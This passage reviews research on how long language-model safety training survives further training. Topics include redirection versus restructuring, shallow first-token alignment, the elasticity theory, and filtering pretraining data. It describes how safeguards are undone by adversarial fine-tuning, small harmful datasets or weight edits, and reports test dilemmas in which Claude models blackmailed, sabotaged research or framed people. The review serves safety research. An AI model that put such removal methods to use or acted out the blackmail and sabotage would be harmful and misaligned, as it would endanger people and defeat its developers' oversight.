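Replay means mixing data like that used in pretraining into fine-tuning. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simplified model, whose output is a weighted mixture of an old behaviour and a new one, to show why replay can help. Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone drives the old behaviour's weight to zero, which is pure redirection because the model still contains that behaviour in full. If a tenth of the training data shows the old behaviour, a weight of a tenth fits the data best. In a real network, replay should also counter random drift, because losing the old encoding would then raise the training loss. The grammar experiments did not include replay, so they cannot confirm this.

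Replay can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the best share of general web text mixed in, the models did as well as ordinary fine-tuning would have with up to 1.87 times as much specialised data. The benefit was largest when pretraining had included none of the specialised data, and for code it disappeared when pretraining had included three quarters of it. Replay also raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by up to 4.5 per cent in web navigation and by 2 per cent on questions in Basque.

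Moving some of the specialised data into pretraining helped further with mathematics and instructions, but not with code. In larger experiments, models with a billion parameters also learned chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs better when the specialised data made up a few per cent of pretraining and was used again for fine-tuning. They also forgot less of the general text, probably because they had less left to learn during fine-tuning. Loss on the specialised data improved by only 0.8 to 2 per cent, with the largest gain for music, which differs greatly from web text. Replay during fine-tuning did not replace this early exposure. Very small datasets were an exception, because repeating them throughout a long pretraining run caused overfitting.

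None of these timing experiments compared representations. Showing a model the data early may move restructuring into pretraining, as midtraining appeared to do for code, but less forgetting alone doesn't show that it does.

### What a forecast has to specify

| Setting | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | learning rate, its schedule and the optimiser | a lower rate delays loss of the encoding more than it delays the change in behaviour |
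| Duration | number of steps and batch size | an encoding can survive the first change in behaviour and decay later |
| Pull on the weights | weight decay, or any penalty for leaving the old weights | weight decay can speed up the loss of an encoding, and a pull towards the old weights can prevent it |
| Trainable weights | all of them, or LoRA with its rank and α | some LoRA settings forget more than full fine-tuning |
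| Source of the answers | the model itself, a similar model or an unrelated one | unfamiliar answers tend to move the model further |
| Data mixture | share of replay, and any similar data in pretraining | both affect how much fine-tuning has to change |

The forecast "this dataset will only redirect the model" is therefore incomplete. A testable version would be "After 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on examples written by another model, using Adam with a constant learning rate of 0.00001, a batch size of 32, and no weight decay or replay, probes fitted to layer 16 before training will still work." The forecast needs a step count because the probes could still work at step 2,000 but fail by step 200,000.

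## How long safety training lasts

Safety training has to survive whatever training comes next, such as a developer's later stages, a customer's fine-tuning or a deliberate attempt to undo it. Many researchers expect it to survive badly, and a common argument for this rests on the difference between redirection and restructuring:

1. Safety training mostly redirects a model, so the features behind harmful behaviour remain.
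2. Further training can cheaply redirect the model back.
3. Safety training therefore wears off under further training.

Measurements inside models support fairly well the claim that safety training mostly redirects representations rather than restructuring them. Deliberate retraining also undoes most safeguards with little effort. But ordinary later training differs from deliberate retraining, and some recent safety training has survived later stages, so the conclusion that safety training doesn't last is too general.

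### How GPT-2 learned to avoid toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxic text in GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model. A linear probe on its last layer distinguished toxic comments from others with 94 per cent accuracy. The researchers then searched for units that push the model's activity in the probe's direction. Each unit has a fixed list of numbers, called its output vector, which it multiplies by the strength of its response and adds to the activity. Several of the vectors they found made insults or swear words more likely. On 1,199 prompts that provoke toxic text, subtracting a single toxic direction from the last layer's activity lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to between 0.245 and 0.305.

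They then trained the model with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. For each pair,

loss = −ln σ(β ln P − β ln N), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

P is the preferred response's probability divided by its probability under the original model, N is the same ratio for the rejected response, and β is a constant. The loss depends only on outputs, so it falls whenever the toxic response becomes less likely relative to the preferred one, whatever happens to the features that produce it.

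Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but left the toxic output vectors almost unchanged. In every part of the model, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The toxic units responded less because earlier layers shifted activations out of the region that triggers them.

Many tiny weight changes can add up to such a shift. In GPT-2, an inactive unit still has a slightly negative response, say −0.1. Suppose training moves the output vectors of 2,000 inactive units by 0.01 each, in the direction opposite to the shift. Because the responses are negative, these changes push toward the shift, and their total effect is 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 2. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in the layers before the toxic units.

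A small direct edit to the weights, without retraining, raised the toxicity score again, to 0.458, so the model had kept what it needed to write toxic text. Its encoding changed in the layers where the shift appears, but a shift that is the same for all inputs removes no information, and CKA wouldn't detect it.

Lee and colleagues found a change spread across the network, whereas Jain and colleagues found wrappers in late layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that preference training spreads the change by discouraging large departures from the original model. Their study covers one small model and a kind of harm that often shows in single words. Refusing a request for dangerous instructions could work differently, because the model has to judge the whole request.

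### The first words of a response

In chat models, safety training may act mainly at the start of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma models with and without safety training and found that the training's effect was concentrated in the first few tokens.

Suppose a model would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" half the time, and safety training lowers this to one time in 10,000. Answers that begin this way become 5,000 times rarer, even if what the model would write after "Sure" hasn't changed. Such training redirects the model at a single point, and anything that restores the original probabilities of the first few tokens undoes it. Qi and colleagues therefore propose a constraint that protects the safety-trained probabilities of those tokens during later fine-tuning. They also note that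 safety could be deep or shallow in ways unrelated to token position.

Whether suppression is shallow depends partly on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged preference training suppressed unsafe responses about three times as much in total as standard DPO in all three models tested. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training, so even standard DPO had some effect well beyond the opening. Staged training also made the models more resistant to attacks that get past the first tokens.

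These are measurements of output probabilities, and a model could suppress harmful words at every position while keeping all the features behind them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined representations by interrupting responses partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then recording the model's activations at that marker. Harmful and harmless cases were linearly separable there, more clearly so further into the response. Activations at the response's own words gave a much weaker signal.

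A model can therefore still hold the information it needs to recognise harm long after its opening words, even while it is writing the harmful text. This supports redirection, but it also means the features needed for refusal can survive when refusal fails. However, the marker may prompt a judgement the model had not made while writing.

### Signs of deeper change

Other measurements fit the redirection account less well. Sinha and colleagues found that features had changed direction and weakened after preference training, which is a larger change than the near-constant shift in GPT-2.

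Malhotra and colleagues found that fine-tuning for harmlessness generally changed the shape of a model's activity more than fine-tuning for helpfulness did. Of their four models, only Phi-3-mini had earlier instruction training, and only Phi-3-mini refused more after fine-tuning. It refused 8 to 40 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the training data. One measure of the shape moved in the opposite direction in Phi-3-mini from the other models.

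A large internal change therefore doesn't guarantee safer behaviour, and much of the change may have little to do with safety. In Gemma-3-1B, the rapid early change was statistically indistinguishable between helpful, harmless and mixed data, so the model could have been adapting to the format of the conversations.

### What later training undoes

According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), safety fine-tuning has rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and several hundred steps are enough to undo methods designed to resist tampering.

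A small amount of data can remove a model's safety behavior or restore it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, ten examples wiped out a chat model's safety score and ten refusals restored it. If the drop shows that the safety training was superficial, the recovery suggests that the damage was also superficial.

Attacks don't reliably show how ordinary fine-tuning will affect safety training, because the attacker chooses data that directly opposes that training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work reporting that harmless data can also weaken safeguards. There is no single figure for how much they weaken. The amount probably depends on the learning rate and batch size, as the loss of old abilities did in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

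A toy example shows how harmless data can damage safety training. Suppose a model scores each request and refuses when the score is positive. It encodes a request as two numbers, the first for harm and the second for any request for help, so a harmful request is (1, 1) and an ordinary one is (0, 1). With readout weights of (2, −1), the model refuses the harmful request, which scores +1, and answers the ordinary one, which scores −1.

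A customer then fine-tunes the model to answer ordinary requests more willingly, with a target score of −3. None of the new examples is harmful, so the harm feature is zero and only the second weight changes, from −1 to −3. The score for the harmful request falls to 2 − 3 = −1, and the model complies even though the harm feature and its weight haven't changed.

Now suppose the model had encoded the harmful request separately, as (1, 0), with weights of (1, −1). The table compares the two encodings after different kinds of later training.

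| Later training | Encodings | Harmful request | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | either | +1 | −1 |
| more willing on ordinary requests | overlapping | −1 | −3 |
| more willing on ordinary requests | separate | +1 | −3 |
| willing on harmful requests | overlapping | −1 | −2 |
| willing on harmful requests | separate | −1 | −1 |

Separate encodings prevent the accidental loss, but they don't protect against someone who trains the model on harmful requests directly. A larger margin also prevents the accidental loss. With overlapping encodings and a first weight of 4 instead of 2, the harmful request's score would fall only from 3 to 1, and the model would still refuse. Strong enough redirection can therefore outlast ordinary fine-tuning.

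### Do models spring back towards pretraining?

Ji and colleagues argue that language models are elastic, meaning that training on a dataset much smaller than the safety data can return a model's behaviour almost to what it was before safety training. They argue that this happens because pretraining uses so much more data than safety training.

Their theory treats a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. The model compresses a large dataset from pretraining, a small one from safety training and a still smaller one from later fine-tuning. As the last dataset grows, the model gets worse at compressing both of the others, but the small dataset suffers more, by a factor of roughly the ratio of their sizes. They compare this to two springs joined end to end:

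F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ.

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is how much further the model's predictions move from that dataset. The force F is the same for both datasets, so if the pretraining data is 100,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's predictions move 100,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining data.

In their experiments, performance fell quickly under further fine-tuning, then much more slowly once the model had returned to its pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. Judging by the training loss, models were also easier to train back than forwards. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts this account and extends it from whole datasets to individual training examples.

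The theory has a serious gap, though, because its theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, while developers train on them one after another. Training in sequence tends to favour the most recent data, which causes catastrophic forgetting. If the amount of data alone decided the outcome, a safety dataset 100,000 times smaller than the pretraining data would hardly have affected the model. The proof also assumes a vocabulary of two symbols and a particular statistical distribution for each dataset.

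The experiments also have a simpler explanation, which doesn't require a force towards pretraining. Relearning something is usually faster than learning it for the first time if the old encoding survives, as Jain and colleagues found with their counting models.

Ji and colleagues also report that more deeply aligned models return faster. A model can return faster and still stay further from its pretrained behaviour, so this finding alone isn't a reason to do less safety training. Suppose two models are 2 and 4 units from their pretrained behaviour, and each step of reverse training removes a tenth of the remaining distance. The first step moves them by 0.2 and 0.4 units, so the more deeply trained model returns twice as fast. After ten steps, it is still 1.39 units away, while the other is 0.70 away. Extra safety training would be counterproductive only if the more deeply trained model ended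 up closer to its pretrained behaviour than the other model.

A better test of elasticity would use later data that favours neither the pretrained behaviour nor the safety training. An elastic model should still drift back towards its pretrained behaviour, while a model that is just forgetting its safety training could drift in any direction.

### Advice, documents and stories

Some developers have tried to make safety training last by changing what it teaches. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several datasets. It tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. The table shows the rate after further training on different data.

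| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best test-like data with about 1/28 as many tokens, although none of its examples required the model to act. It also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like dilemmas lowered misbehaviour scores on those tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

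The quality of the advice mattered. Before training, a model rewrote each response to match Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent, almost as high as with no advice data.

In another experiment, researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then on ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. Models also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material in chat form.

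Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining, including science fiction about AIs, in situations its safety training didn't cover. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. This resembles a model reverting under further training, but it happens without any. Some safeguards that seem to have worn off may never have covered the situation where they failed.

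To test whether the gains last, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage, and safety continued to improve. But the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness, so the experiment shows that later safety training doesn't erase the effect of the documents, but not what fine-tuning on unrelated or opposing data would do.

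### Broad and narrow generalisation

Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a statement of research priorities, so it deserves less weight than a measured failure rate. Still, it fits the results from test-like dilemmas and Kutasov and colleagues' finding that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe.

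Lindsey gives another reason not to rely on behavioural evidence alone. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so it may be harder to tell from their outputs why they behave well.

By contrast, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in long audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A short intervention can evidently generalise well, at least when the failure is well defined and easy to measure. These tests measured how widely a fix generalises, but not how much later training it can withstand.

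In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, including truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. The model with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside its training and averaged 9.1 points higher across all 53. After correcting for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. When all the trait data came from health conversations, Jagadeesh and colleagues still found improvements on 17 tests unrelated to health.

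The researchers then fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. The model without the trait training became much worse at health questions and behaved worse in other areas, as in emergent misalignment. The model with the trait training declined only somewhat less on health questions, but far less in other areas. Its safety training gave little protection against the behaviour that the new data taught directly, but limited how far bad behaviour spread to other areas.

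The other model in the fine-tuning test had received no reinforcement learning, so any reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this flaw by calling the evidence preliminary.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Their version also generalised to other safety tests and resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. Results on other models were much weaker. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. They do not list resistance to harmful fine-tuning among the results they reproduced.

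### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

If fine-tuning can only hide what a model learned in pretraining, a developer could keep that material out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first selected documents containing at least two terms from a list, which made up about 8 per cent of the collection. The strictest version of the filter discarded all of these. Another version used a trained classifier late in pretraining to put harmless documents back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training computation.

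Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the topic without harming their general abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. This advantage follows from the redirection argument, because an attacker has no old encoding to recover and has to teach the knowledge from the beginning.

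But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion used to train each model, so the result does not show that the protection is permanent. The unfiltered model was also a modest baseline, scoring about 50 per cent on a four-choice test of the topic, where guessing would score 25. A stronger model might be able to infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A safeguard added after pretraining reduced this, but none of the defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

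Filtering works for knowledge that is rare and easy to identify. It is less suited to deception or blackmail, which need no specialist facts and appear throughout ordinary writing. A model trained on no text about deception would also have difficulty recognising it. For these behaviours, developers can add data instead, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their stories. If models do revert to behaviour learned in pretraining, both filtering and adding data change that behaviour.

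Adding documents to the training data is less dependable than leaving knowledge out of it. O'Brien and colleagues report negative results from training on synthetic documents at large scale, and the model in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* did not always follow the charter it had learned.

### Why restructuring is not the same as durability

Safety training that tries to restructure a model's representations does not necessarily last long. Circuit breaking, one of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, trains the model so that its activity on harmful material is at right angles to what it was before, while its activity on harmless material stays the same. This is meant to scramble the old encoding so that no linear readout can use it. Against adversarial fine-tuning, circuit breaking lasted less than a tenth as long as filtering.

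A possible reason is that the information survives in new directions, so relearning is still quick. Probes fitted to the new activity could test this, but O'Brien and colleagues judged the safeguards by how well the models answered questions.

Restructuring can also generalise badly, as it did in Yang and Park's models with poor maps. Safety training on a narrow set of test-like dilemmas could likewise create new features that respond to those dilemmas and little else. Such features might last a long time without making the model safer in other situations.

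Redirection, however, may last if it relies on features that the model uses constantly. Later training tends to preserve these features because losing them would raise the loss on ordinary tasks. It doesn't preserve features that no longer affect the output, and in Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments such features eventually decayed through random drift. A refusal that depends on the model's general understanding of what a user wants should therefore be safer from drift than one that depends on a feature built only for refusing. But it is also more exposed to interference, as in the toy case, where the ordinary request and the harmful one shared a feature.

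Drift could make safety training more durable over time. If further training leaves the harmful behaviour unused for long enough, its encoding may decay, which would make the behaviour slower to relearn. Drift would not help when the harmful behaviour uses the same features as useful abilities. Knowledge of chemistry, for example, would survive because legitimate questions keep it in use.

Studies of large or recent models have not yet connected these ideas, because the ones that tested later training mostly measured behaviour, and the ones that examined representations seldom trained the models further.

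| Study | What it measured | Later change it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Bai and colleagues | weights, activity and toxicity | a direct edit, without training |
| Malhotra and colleagues | shape of the activity, refusals and output probabilities | none |
| Ji and colleagues | outputs | fine-tuning away from the aligned behaviour |
| Kutasov and colleagues | behaviour | reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
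| Jagadeesh and colleagues | behaviour | fine-tuning on bad medical advice |
| O'Brien and colleagues | answers to test questions | up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning |

Jain and colleagues and Luo and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence, but in small models and mostly on artificial tasks. A direct test would start with several copies of one model that refuse equally often after different kinds of safety training. Researchers would measure how far each copy's representations had changed, then fine-tune all the copies in the same way, once with harmless data and once with data that opposes the safety training. If restructuring makes safety training last, the copies whose representations changed most should show the smallest drop in refusals.
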